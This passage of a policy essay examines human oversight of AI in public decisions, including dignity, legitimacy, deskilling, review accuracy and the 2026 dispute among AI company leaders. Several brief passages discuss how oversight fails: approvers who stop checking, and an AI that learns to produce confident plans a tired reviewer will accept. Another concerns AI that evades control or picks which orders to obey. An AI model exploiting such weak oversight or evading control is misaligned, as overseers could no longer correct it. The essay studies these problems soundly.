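Huq doubts that this second interest can support a right to a human decision. Criminal defendants have some of the strongest rights to take part in their own cases, but they usually do so through lawyers and may find the procedure as baffling as any algorithm. Huq adds that another machine may explain an algorithm's output better than a person can. But a defendant's lawyer still addresses a judge who can be persuaded, so the comparison with lawyers supports giving claimants an adviser more than it supports doing without a hearing.

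A claimant can't ask for reasons if she doesn't know that software was involved. This is a central concern of *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the UK's Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The committee found that people are often unaware of AI that affects their rights, and that gaps between regulators leave some of them without redress.

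The committee's report makes 20 formal recommendations, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). Organisations would have to disclose their use of AI in systems that significantly affect people and explain what they use it for. Systems that pose a high risk to human rights would need approval before deployment, and a new regulator could take systems off the market. The committee would also ban very powerful AI that risks causing widespread, serious harm, including by evading human control. Ministers had two months to respond, and the recommendations won't become law unless ministers act on them.

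The committee also said that a "human in the loop" is not enough by itself. It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach a view that isn't simply shaped by the system's output. Crick (2026), in *Human rights in the loop*, adds that the reviewer must have the power to act on that view in the time available. Current UK rules are more permissive. The data protection regulator, the ICO, says employers may either involve a person meaningfully in a decision or automate it fully with legal safeguards.

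### Dignity

An AI's decision might wrong someone even if it is correct and well explained. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight*, bases this claim on "recognition respect", which people deserve simply because they are moral agents. A man facing life in prison deserves to be sentenced by someone who grasps what the sentence means for a human life and endorses it as her own judgment. A clerk who reads out a computer's sentence doesn't do that. Susienka thinks AI can't either, because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability.

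Unlike worries about the responsibility gap, Susienka's complaint applies even when nothing has gone wrong. It also concerns the citizens who hand decisions over to AI. If they stop making hard decisions about one another, they may lose the habit of asking whether their laws are just, and with it some of their dignity as people who take responsibility for their society.

Huq replies that a human decision can be more humiliating than a machine's. A claimant may have to describe her failures to a powerful stranger who sizes her up in a few minutes and may dislike her. People who use Woebot, a therapy chatbot, have said it is easier to talk to because they don't feel judged. Benefit claimants already face a lot of stigma, so some might prefer a machine for the same reason. Huq also suspects that what seems dehumanising now may seem ordinary to the next generation.

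The two positions are closer than they look, because Susienka claims a right to a human decision only in some high-stakes cases and wants the public to work out which ones. On either view, a caseworker who approves a refusal in two minutes adds little, because she bears almost none of the decision's moral weight and never meets the claimant.

The agency would better respect claimants' dignity by giving a few cases much more time. Suppose 2,000 of its refusals each year leave a household with no income. A half-hour meeting about each would take 1,000 hours, compared with nearly 17,000 for a ten-minute check of every claim. Claimants should be free to decline the meeting, since some would find it more degrading than a letter.

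### Officials who can refuse

Suppose a minister orders the benefits agency to stop paying claims in districts that voted for the opposition. If 100 caseworkers decide the claims, any of them can refuse, resign or call a journalist. If software decides them, the minister may need only one engineer to change a setting. If each person has an independent 5 percent chance of refusing or reporting the order, the chance that at least one person does so is 99 percent with the caseworkers and 5 percent with the engineer.

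Real officials don't decide independently, because they fear the same punishment and watch what their colleagues do. Officials have carried out terrible orders together many times in history. But even if the 100 caseworkers behaved like ten independent people, there would be a 40 percent chance that someone resisted, eight times the chance with one engineer.

Huq also argues that machines let a state use its power with fewer resources, so requiring human involvement slows the state down. Whether this is good depends on what the state is doing. It might restrain the use of lethal drones, but it would also delay benefits. Huq sees some appeal in leaving officials room to second-guess lawmakers, and Susienka mentions people who defied the Fugitive Slave Act, the American law on returning people who had escaped slavery.

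Letting officials refuse wicked orders also lets them refuse just ones. In 2015 Kim Davis, an elected county clerk in Kentucky, refused to issue marriage licences after the Supreme Court had recognised same-sex couples' right to marry. A caseworker who is free to defy the minister could use that freedom against claimants she disapproves of.

The agency can get most of the protection without giving caseworkers that freedom. It could require several officials to approve any change to the software's rules, record every instruction in a log open to outside auditors, and give legal protection to staff who refuse unlawful orders. The officials, auditors and staff would then be checking the minister's orders rather than individual claims. Huq likewise thinks a political system can allow for second-guessing somewhere other than in individual decisions.

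A developer could instead train the software to refuse unlawful orders, but whoever controls its training could remove the refusal. Software that decides for itself which orders to follow is also harder to correct when its aims are wrong. Relying on people who can refuse the minister's orders doesn't make the software harder to correct.

### The case for an authorised machine

The comparison so far has mostly been with a decent official. A fairer comparison might be with a caseworker who favours people she likes, gives no reasons and never has her decisions reviewed. A system authorised by parliament that applies published rules accurately and lets claimants contest the result seems more legitimate than she does.

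Huq examines the grounds for a general right to a human decision and finds none of them sufficient. He tentatively suggests a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision" instead. At a minimum, this right would require that the system not rely on flawed training data and that it meet common industry standards of performance. Huq leaves for later work the question of what due process, privacy and equality would add.

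This is a persuasive case against making a person approve every claim, but it is weaker against the argument that public power must come from the people. Huq asks whether an individual has a right to a human decision, and he admits in a footnote that he offers no full theory of what makes a state legitimate. His defence of an authorised machine also depends on somebody with a mandate from voters passing the law and being able to repeal it.

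Contestability is another reason to involve people. Some claimants will argue on appeal that the rule itself is unfair to people in their position, and only someone with public authority can agree to change it. A second, independent AI might still be good at finding factual mistakes.

Huq would keep machines away from decisions with an ethical element because, in 2020, he saw no prospect of their making such decisions well. That reason looks weaker now that language models discuss ethical questions fluently. His conclusion still holds as a matter of authority, because being good at weighing fairness against cost doesn't give anyone the right to do it for everyone else.

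### The dispute among AI company leaders

In November 2026 the heads of several AI companies argued in public about handing decisions to much more capable systems. Mills (2026) reported on the disagreement for Axios in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency*. *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reported that Alexandr Wang of Meta and Sam Altman of OpenAI warned against a "handover" of society or a loss of "agency and control".

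Dario Amodei of Anthropic replied the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will. Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, reports that Amodei believes no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up legitimacy or self-determination. He wants AI to remain subject to legitimate democratic processes. Constantin (2026), in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*, reports that Amodei accused his rivals of sloganeering and that Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft agreed with him.

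Amodei opposes letting AI govern people, but he distinguishes this from letting it carry out tasks. In an Axios story that appears in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic CEO rejects notion that humans should surrender free will to AI* (2026), he says that giving AI more freedom in tasks such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug would often be desirable and save many lives.

The benefits agency shows how hard it is to draw that line, because calculating someone's entitlement is a task but refusing her money is an act of government. The German discretion test is more useful here because it depends on whether the decision leaves a choice open. Even that test could fail if the state automates one step at a time. If AI drafts the benefit rules, sets the thresholds, and decides the claims and appeals, a minister might approve each change and still end up controlling very little.

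Keeping humans in charge isn't enough for democratic legitimacy, because those humans might be the executives of AI companies, whom voters can't remove. A referendum in favour of handing power to an AI wouldn't fully solve the problem either, at least if the handover were permanent, because later voters couldn't reverse what today's voters had agreed to.

### What people regard as legitimate

Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a decision-maker has the right to decide, and that belief can be mistaken. A claimant may accept a decision from an official who had no authority to make it, or resent a fair decision made under a good law.

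In some of the early experiments on how people judge algorithms, Kirsten Martin and Ari Waldman showed participants short scenarios and varied details such as the importance of the decision, the data behind it and the safeguards. *Governing algorithmic decisions* (2022), which dealt with public policy, found that human supervision made algorithmic decisions seem more legitimate even when they were likely to contain significant errors. Supervision helped most with decisions that greatly affect people's lives, such as parole and healthcare. Participants also penalised people more heavily than algorithms for the same mistakes.

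Their companion study of business decisions, *Are Algorithmic Decisions Legitimate?* (2022), found that notices and impact assessments generally made no difference. An appeal process did make bad outcomes seem more legitimate. But most of that benefit disappeared when a company used arbitrary or morally dubious factors, such as the day of the week or a person's race.

Later results are less encouraging about whether safeguards can win over the public. Grimmelikhuijsen (2023), in *Explaining Why the Computer Says No*, used two scenarios, a refused visa and a suspicion of welfare fraud. Explaining the decision did more for trust than opening the algorithm to inspection, but the effects weren't consistent across the scenarios. In *Do Citizens Trust Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence?* (2023), Kleizen and colleagues found that telling members of the public about measures such as human review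 and legal compliance in government AI projects had little or no effect on their trust or support. People's existing trust in government and in AI predicted their answers much better.

The difference may come from what participants had to judge, since a safeguard may seem more important in a scenario about one parole decision than in a general description of a government project. None of these participants had actually lost a benefit or gone through an appeal, so the experiments are weak evidence of how claimants would react.

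The finding about errors should worry the agency more than reassure it, because the agency can gain public acceptance without improving any decisions if a supervisor makes a faulty system look legitimate. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, warns that organisations have a reason to create the appearance of human involvement, and that people's trust is misplaced if the oversight doesn't work.

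Beliefs still matter, because public pressure can make a government abandon a system that works. Huq describes how Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes. In 2018 the city gave in to community pressure and went back to human judgment, and it found far fewer defective pipes. The residents may have had good reasons to distrust their officials, but the change led to more digging in the wrong places. A city in that position needs to earn trust before it launches the tool.

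### Laux's six principles

Laux's proposal starts from the idea that democracies earn trust by planning for distrust. Elections, courts and the separation of powers all assume that people in office may be incompetent or have bad motives. The same is true of people who oversee AI, so Laux derives six principles for organising their work:

| Principle | What it requires | What the agency could do |
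|---|---|---|
| Justification | Evidence that overseers are competent to do their job | Publish test results for the software and its reviewers before launch |
| Periodical mandates | Limited terms for overseers | Replace the outside auditor every four years |
| Collective decisions | More than one decision-maker | Have three people hear each appeal |
| Limited competence | Limits on any one body's powers | Keep the office that sets thresholds from hearing appeals |
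| Justiciability and accountability | A way to challenge decisions and overseers | Let claimants appeal and then go to court |
| Transparency | Public information about how oversight works | Report how often reviewers change a decision, in plain language |

Justification is the most demanding requirement. Laux takes up a proposal that public bodies should explain in writing why they want an algorithm and give evidence that any planned human oversight works. This would have exposed many arrangements in which a reviewer only appears to be in control. The requirement is easier to meet for safety than for fairness, because people agree that deaths are bad but disagree about what refusal rate is fair.

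The principles can conflict. An auditor who serves a short term is less likely to grow too close to the software company, but she may leave just as she begins to understand its product. Laux suggests combining rotation with a minimum standard of skill. A fixed term also lets the agency regularly reconsider whether it still needs the role.

The AI Act requires two people to confirm a biometric match, but Laux objects that two are almost always too few to gain from pooling their judgments. Suppose each reviewer is right 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. If two reviewers must both confirm a match, they accept 4 percent of false matches but reject 36 percent of true ones. A majority of three gets about 10 percent wrong, whether the matches are true or false. The two-person rule therefore makes sense if the main concern is accusing the wrong person. The agency's appeal panel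 should care about both kinds of mistake, so it would do better with three members.

### Whom to appoint, and what to publish

For legitimacy, most of the agency's overseers should have a public mandate. The minister or a senior appointee should approve the benefit rules, the thresholds and the balance between different kinds of mistake. Technicians should explain what each option would do but shouldn't make the choice. Members of the appeal panel need to be independent of the agency and able to overturn its decisions.

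Claimants should have a place too, since they know things about the system that the minister doesn't. A panel of 12 claimants meeting eight days a year would take fewer than 800 hours in total. *From Efficiency to Deliberation* (Ohren, Calderón Lüning and colleagues, 2026) describes four workshops, in Brussels, Madrid, Kraków and Dublin, that tried a similar approach called "democracy-in-the-loop". Participants used AI tools in group discussions, with deliberate interruptions that slowed them down and gave them a chance to question the tools. The workshops were about AI in public deliberation, not benefits, so they suggest a method for a claimants' panel but don't prove that one would work.

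Ohren and colleagues also describe how such panels go wrong. Choosing members is a political act, even when software does it. An algorithm meant to select members fairly for the Global Assembly, a citizens' forum, excluded people from Pacific Island states, which are among the places that climate change affects most. Governments also sometimes consult citizens only to lend symbolic support to a decision they have already made. The agency's panel should therefore have some real power, such as the right to suspend a new rule until the minister has publicly answered its objections. It shouldn't have the final say, because taxpayers and future claimants also have a stake in the rules.

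All these people, and the wider public, need to see more than single decisions. The agency should publish its rules, the reasons for its thresholds, its error rates for different groups and the number of successful appeals. It should also tell each claimant that software was involved, which facts and rules led to the result, and where she can appeal and by what date.

Publishing everything would help some people commit fraud. If the agency announces that it investigates anyone whose reported income falls by more than 40 percent in a month, some people will report a fall of 39 percent. The agency could publish the kinds of evidence it uses and how often it accuses innocent people, and show the exact threshold only to the auditor, the appeal panel and a committee of parliament.

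## Oversight to preserve human skill

An appeal panel can correct the agency's software only if its members still know how to decide a claim. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft, explains how people lose that kind of knowledge. Designers automate what they can and leave the rest to operators, who have to handle the hard cases without the easy ones that used to keep them in practice. Operators usually take over when something has gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual even though lack of practice has left them with less.

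An experienced operator can bring a plant to a new setting with a few smooth adjustments. Someone who has only been watching the plant will overshoot and have to correct, and he may not know whether the swings come from a fault or from his own clumsiness. His knowledge also fades, because people recall best what they use often. Bainbridge doubted that classroom teaching could replace practice, since people understand and remember little of what they have never applied.

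The loss of skill can take a generation to appear. In 1983, many of the people monitoring automated plants had once run them by hand, and Bainbridge reported a concern that they were relying on skills their successors would never acquire. The agency's first reviewers will also have decided claims themselves for years. If they catch the software's mistakes, that is poor evidence that reviewers hired in 2040 who have never decided a claim will do so too.

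### Three reasons to keep a skill

The agency may need people who can decide claims when the software can't, for instance after a cyberattack or when the AI Act obliges the agency to suspend it. If the software were out of use for a month and each claim took 30 minutes to decide from scratch, the roughly 8,300 claims that arrived would take nearly 4,200 hours, or the work of 30 full-time caseworkers. Ten caseworkers are enough to check every one of the software's decisions at ten minutes each, but they would fall far behind if they had to decide the claims themselves, however skilled they were.

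Caseworkers also need skill to judge the software's answers while it is running, though less than they need to serve as a fallback. A reviewer doesn't have to be fast or remember every form, but she must be able to tell when an answer can't be right and work out why.

Some people value a skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of a plant where the operators switched the process to manual on the night shift unless managers were present. Skill gives workers status and the confidence that they could take over from the automation. Without it, their job is boring but still carries a lot of responsibility. These would be reasons to preserve skill even if the software never failed. They are good reasons to let people do work they value, but poor ones for giving claimants slower or worse decisions.

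### Colonoscopies without AI

*Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* (2026) distinguishes deskilling, where people lose an ability they had; never-skilling, where they don't acquire one because the AI does the work that would have taught them; and mis-skilling, where they pick up bad habits from an AI's mistakes.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) provides the best-known evidence of deskilling. Four Polish clinics introduced an AI tool that marks possible growths on the screen during a colonoscopy, and used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the tool in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 percent of 795 patients before and 22.4 percent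 of 648 patients after. The true fall was probably between 1.6 and 10.5 percentage points, and the researchers still found a fall after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

This design compares two periods, so anything else that changed between them could explain the fall. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study, and the clinics used the spare capacity to see more people from their waiting lists. The number of colonoscopies in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. Different patients or busier doctors might have lowered the detection rate without any loss of skill.

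Detection on the days with AI was 25.3 percent, also below the original 28.4 percent, although that difference could be chance. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI by comparing it with doctors whose skills AI had already weakened. But a change in patients or workload would also have lowered detection on days with and without AI.

If the AI was the cause, the doctors may have lost concentration more than skill. They averaged nearly 28 years' experience, and three months is a short time to forget how to recognise an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to AI become less motivated and less focused without it.

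*Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no other direct evidence of deskilling among clinicians. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) followed a single Japanese centre for three years after it put AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. In 4,712 matched colonoscopies, detection without AI didn't decline, and doctors who had been good at finding adenomas got better even when the AI was off. An accompanying editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, welcomed the result but noted that the research team included developers of the AI and that the study left out beginners.

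Neither study randomly assigned doctors to work with or without AI, so neither can settle whether AI causes deskilling. In a better trial, randomly assigned groups would work with or without AI for a year, and then everyone would be tested without it.

Office workers may be a closer comparison for the agency. Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* describes a group of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. This case study covers only one group, but it covers long-term reliance, which a three-month study can't.

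### Learning with AI

The evidence for never-skilling is stronger, because researchers have run randomised experiments. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, an Anthropic study, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly divided 52 programmers into two groups and asked them to complete two tasks using a software library that was new to them. One group could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50 percent and the other group 67 percent, according to Scientific American. The AI group also didn't finish the tasks significantly faster.

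The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill a person most needs to check an AI's work. Programmers without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves, which probably helped them learn this skill. Scores also varied with how people used the assistant. Four who left all the coding to it averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65 percent. These groups were small and people chose their own approach, so only the overall gap is good evidence of cause and effect.

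*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports larger experiments. In one, 585 people solved three easy fraction problems alone, then 11 harder ones with or without an AI assistant, then three more alone. On the last three, people who had used AI got 71 percent right, compared with 77 percent for the others. An earlier version found a bigger gap, 57 percent to 74 percent, but its rules for excluding people may have left the AI group with weaker participants.

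Most people in the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they got 65 percent right at the end. Those who asked for hints got 76 percent, almost the same as people who had no AI. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a newer experiment with logic puzzles, also found that people who requested AI help did worse once they lost it, and that they requested it more often when it cost them less.

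These sessions were short and the tests followed almost immediately. Liu and colleagues took the AI away without warning and paid people the same however well they did, so some may have stopped trying. More generally, *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that experiments can measure learning only in small groups, while records of everyday AI use cover far more people but don't show what they have learned. The experiments still give the agency good reason to worry about trainees who ask the software for the answer before trying a claim themselves.

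### Watching and doing

A caseworker who reviews the software's decisions all day may not stay good at making them. Airlines have relied on a similar assumption, that pilots will keep their skills by checking the flight computer's work. Pilots are supposed to check a new course against a chart when the computer sets one, and to do their own rough calculation when it works out where to begin a descent.

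Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the controls and scan the instruments fairly well, but they did much worse at the mental tasks that the computer normally handles for them. Only one navigated the whole arrival, approach and aborted landing without a significant error. When the researchers secretly made an altimeter faulty, every pilot remarked that something was wrong, but the five who didn't check it against another altimeter all strayed from their assigned altitude.

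The researchers also asked pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the flight computer on, pilots were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent when they had to navigate for themselves. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and differences in mind-wandering accounted for about 30 percent of the variation in errors between pilots.

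Casner and colleagues had no test results from before these pilots used automation, so they couldn't measure how much skill anyone had lost. The inattentive pilots may always have been poor navigators. But the pilots had spent most of their careers supervising automation, and that clearly hadn't kept all of them able to navigate. Pilots might preserve the skill by following every step in their heads, but people find that hard to keep up. Bainbridge notes that even a highly motivated person can't pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

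Mitchell and colleagues go further and claim that "oversight degrades the overseer". An AI agent asks for so many approvals that its user starts granting them out of habit. She then has fewer occasions to look for evidence or work through a problem herself, so her judgment gets worse and she approves still more readily. If developers count her approvals as successes when they train the next version, her declining skill would also affect the system, which may learn to produce confident, easily skimmed plans that a tired person will accept.

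This account is plausible, but some of the evidence comes from people who were mainly using AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than overseeing it. Mitchell and colleagues consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. The evidence from the Japanese doctors is a reason not to rule out adaptation. Even so, the pilots' results are enough to show that the agency shouldn't count time spent approving claims as practice in deciding them.

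### Practice without AI

Aviation has the most developed rules for practice. *Flightpath Management* (2022), from the US regulator, the FAA, encourages airlines to have pilots fly by hand, at times for the entire departure and arrival, and with different combinations of automatic systems switched off. The European regulator, EASA, revised its own advice in *Manual Flight Training and Operations* (2025), though the recommendations aren't mandatory. An FAA safety alert adds that flights with extra crew can leave some pilots with little practice, so airlines should make sure everyone gets a turn.

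Some evidence suggests that practice matters for manual flying skill. Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014), in *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, compared 57 pilots with very different amounts of practice and training and found a significant difference in how well they flew. A paper from ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, reports that first officers on the Airbus A340, a long-haul aircraft, generally had more difficulty than those on the smaller A320. In both studies, the groups may also have differed in ways other than practice.

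Bainbridge suggested giving operators a short period of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice if that was impossible. A very simple simulator can teach how a process behaves, but people need a realistic one to learn fast reactions. The exercises also have to vary. In the 747 experiment, pilots who had practised dealing with puzzling instruments in their airline training did no better than the rest. One likely reason is that airlines rehearse each kind of emergency with a single example, according to slides from NASA.

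In *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, the European Society for Organ Transplantation recommends periodic "AI-off" practice. But switching the AI off may not be enough. The Polish doctors still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI after the tool arrived, so if it did weaken their skills, frequent practice didn't prevent that. A doctor who misses an adenoma usually doesn't find out, so those colonoscopies gave little feedback on misses.

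### A practice rota for the agency

To preserve skill, the agency needs many people who each do some of the work, whereas a few excellent reviewers might be enough to catch errors. It could train 30 people, including reviewers, appeals staff and trainees, to decide claims from scratch, and have each decide 100 claims a year without seeing the software's answer. At 30 minutes a claim, this would take 1,500 hours a year, a little less than one full-time job. Nobody knows whether 100 claims is enough, so the agency would have to test people and adjust the number.

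Trainees should do more of the work themselves. Until they are competent, they could decide ordinary claims on their own, using AI to explain a rule but not to apply it. The experiments on programming and fractions give some support for this, because people who asked for explanations or hints did better than those who asked for answers.

As when checking for errors, everyone on the rota should have the whole file and record a decision before seeing the software's answer. They then need to learn whether they were right. The auditor's 1,000 randomly chosen files are better for this than the software's answers, because she has already established the right answer for each, whereas people relying on the software would learn its mistakes too. Staff could practise on her files after the claims are closed, with some unusual cases added.

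The agency can't judge how well this works from everyday output. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (Yao, 2026), a study of 10,419 competitive programmers, points out that two people can produce the same work with AI when only one has learned the skill. Supervised contests that ban AI seem to show which one has. Asking people isn't reliable either. In a study described by the Flight Safety Foundation, about three-quarters of 30 pilots said they often practised basic instrument flying, yet their average grades were well below the official standard. So the agency should test everyone without AI each year, as well as measuring reviewers' catch rates.

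Managers will be tempted to cancel practice when they are busy, because it looks like a slow way to do what the software does in seconds. Mitchell and colleagues recommend removing productivity targets that discourage careful review. The agency should also exempt practice hours from productivity targets.

### Which skills are worth the cost

Many lost skills weren't worth keeping. Satellite navigation has made people worse at finding their way without it, and most seem happy with the trade. Likewise, few claimants would want the agency to pay caseworkers to do long division by hand.

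The answer is to preserve only the skills that serve one of the three purposes. Shen and Tamkin's quiz focused on understanding code and finding its faults. They left out writing code, partly because anyone can look up the exact wording of a command. Caseworkers could likewise forget the software's codes and menus, but they should still know what counts as income, which documents prove it and what to ask when two documents conflict. If the agency had a second, independent system that could take over in an outage, it would need fewer people as a fallback, but reviewers would still have to know enough to judge the answers.

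The more serious objection is that practising without AI may harm current patients, while most of the benefit goes to future ones. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) compared randomly selected American veterans' hospitals that received AI with others that didn't. The share of patients in whom doctors found an adenoma rose from 50.7 to 54.9 percent at hospitals with AI and fell from 51.8 to 51.1 percent at the others. The researchers left open whether the doctors lost any skill. But if a hospital switches the AI off for 100 patients so that doctors can practise, about five of those patients may leave with an adenoma that the doctor would have found with AI.

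Hospitals can avoid much of this by using recordings and simulators. Airlines can't as easily move all their practice off real flights, and ACT ARC, a committee that advises the FAA, recommended that they formally assess the risks of manual flying with passengers aboard. Simulators also can't include faults that nobody has thought of, so Bainbridge proposed teaching general problem-solving strategies as well as responses to particular faults.

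A benefits agency can safely give caseworkers live claims to practice on if it compares their answers with the software's before telling the claimant. Suppose the software gets 1 percent of claims wrong, caseworkers working alone get 5 percent wrong, and their mistakes are unrelated. Suppose also that a senior colleague decides when they disagree, and is right 90 percent of the time.

| How the agency decides the 3,000 practice claims | Expected mistakes |
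|---|---|
| Software alone | 30 |
| Caseworker alone | 150 |
| Both separately, with a senior colleague settling disagreements | About 19 |

Claimants in the practice group would then get slightly better decisions than everyone else, although they might wait a little longer. The senior colleague would have to settle about 177 disagreements, adding roughly 90 hours of work a year.

At €40 an hour, the whole scheme costs the taxpayer about €64,000 a year. If the software fails for a month once a decade, the agency spends about €77 on practice for each of the 8,300 claims that arrive during the failure. This seems a reasonable price for sparing someone a month without benefits. If the software failed only once a century, the figure would be about €770, and the agency might do better to pay everyone provisionally until the software is working again. Bainbridge saw the same problem in industry,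 where the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training because their operators get the least practice.

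## Whether human review still helps when AI makes fewer errors than people

Although the caseworkers in the practice scheme were wrong five times as often as the software, they helped the agency make fewer mistakes, but only under favourable assumptions. Most tests of real reviewers have found worse results.

### Noise or a useful second opinion

Sceptics say that a reviewer who is less accurate than the AI can only add errors. Suppose the software gets 99 percent of yes-or-no claims right, a caseworker working alone gets 90 percent right, and their mistakes are unrelated. In 1,000 claims they will disagree about 108 times, and the software will be right in 99 of those cases and the caseworker in nine. Using the software alone, the agency would make 10 mistakes. If the caseworker always insists on her own answer, it makes 100. If she always defers to the software, it still makes 10 and also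 pays her salary.

Defenders of review reply that she doesn't have to treat every disagreement the same way. In five of the nine cases where she is right, she may have a document that proves it. In two of the 99 where she is wrong, she may mistakenly think she has such proof. If she overrides the software in those seven cases and accepts its decision in the rest, the agency's mistakes fall from 10 to seven.

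Both sides have their arithmetic right. They disagree about whether reviewers can tell when they know better than the machine.

### Good systems are the hardest to supervise

The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that supervisors do worst with systems that are good but not fully dependable. They call this the control problem. A system that often fails keeps its supervisor alert. As it improves, she has less to do, starts to assume it is right, and turns to other work. If it still fails now and then, she will probably miss the failure. Once the system is almost perfect, her inattention does little harm because it rarely fails. Zerilli and colleagues draw on decades of research in aviation, shipping, driving and industry, which found that experts are about as prone to this inattention as novices and that training does little to prevent it.

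For high-stakes decisions, Zerilli and colleagues recommend using only systems that are significantly better than people at the task. Such a system should do its part of the work alone, while people do the parts they are better at. Reviewers should effectively be barred from changing its answers, because their changes tend to introduce errors. Zerilli and colleagues make an exception for obviously weak tools that have information people lack, because nobody is tempted to trust such tools blindly.

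One of their examples is close to the benefits agency. New Zealand's public accident insurer handles about two million injury claims a year and accepts about 96 percent of them. In 2018 it planned to introduce software that could accept simple claims but not refuse any. Staff would review every claim the software didn't accept. They could then spend their time on the decisions that could hurt a claimant, and wouldn't have to check the easy approvals.

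The weakness in this advice is that "better than people" describes an average at the time of testing. Software that makes fewer errors than caseworkers over a whole year may make many more than they would in the week after a form changes. If nobody is allowed to change the software's answers, someone still has to notice when it is no longer accurate enough to justify that rule.

### What the experiments found on average

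The best-known evidence against human review is a meta-analysis, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better.

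The average combines two opposite results. When people were better than the AI, the pair did 0.46 standard deviations better than people alone. When the AI was better, the pair did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone. In one set of experiments, the AI was right 73 percent of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people alone were right 55 percent of the time and the pair 69 percent. On the birds, people alone were right 81 percent of the time and the pair 90 percent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI's answer. If so, reviewers are worse at choosing between their own answer and the AI's when the AI is better at the task, which is when agencies most want to use it.

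That evidence is old and mostly concerns AI that classifies or predicts. *Confirmation bias* (2025) also notes that the loss disappeared when the analysis included only studies from 2022 and 2023, which might have meant the problem was fading.

This pattern has persisted in experiments with generative AI. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) used AI agents to find and analyse 420 newer papers. People with AI again did better than people alone. In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI, with a likely range of 0.18 to 0.52. The human checks on the agents' work were small. The results also varied widely between experiments, so the average is a poor forecast for any one workplace.

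Most participants in these experiments were doing a task with AI advice rather than overseeing a system that would otherwise have acted alone. For an agency that could run its software without reviewers, the relevant comparison is still with AI alone.

### Physicians who had the right answer in front of them

Randomised trials of medical diagnosis have repeatedly found that physicians using AI score lower than the AI alone. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, tested 50 physicians on written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored about two percentage points higher than those without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

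Better design narrowed the gap between the AI alone and physicians using it. In *From Tool to Teammate*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025) gave 70 American physicians a version of GPT-4 that compared its assessment with theirs and commented on the differences. Physicians scored 75 percent with conventional resources and 82 or 85 percent with the AI, depending on whether they or the AI went first. The AI alone scored 87 percent in the main analysis, but its lead over the physicians who used it could be due to chance.

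In *Randomized Controlled Trial of Large Language Model–Assisted Diagnostic Accuracy in Nephrology*, Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues (2026) found that clinicians using GPT-5 were less accurate than GPT-5 alone. They gave difficult kidney cases to 97 clinicians, three-quarters of them kidney specialists. The clinicians' top three diagnoses included the right one in 37 percent of cases without AI and 58 percent with GPT-5's suggestions. The figure for GPT-5 alone was 77 percent.

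The AI's wrong suggestions rarely misled these clinicians, changing only one of 69 correct first answers to a wrong one. The clinicians lost accuracy by ignoring good suggestions. When the clinician's first answer was wrong and the AI's was right, the clinician kept the wrong answer in 93 of 178 cases. They trusted the AI too little because they couldn't recognise that its diagnosis was better than theirs.

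Developers have since replaced the models in all three trials with stronger ones, so the gap may now be wider. The cases were also tidy written summaries, each built around a single diagnosis, whereas on a ward somebody first has to find out which facts belong in the summary.

### Radiologists and heart sounds

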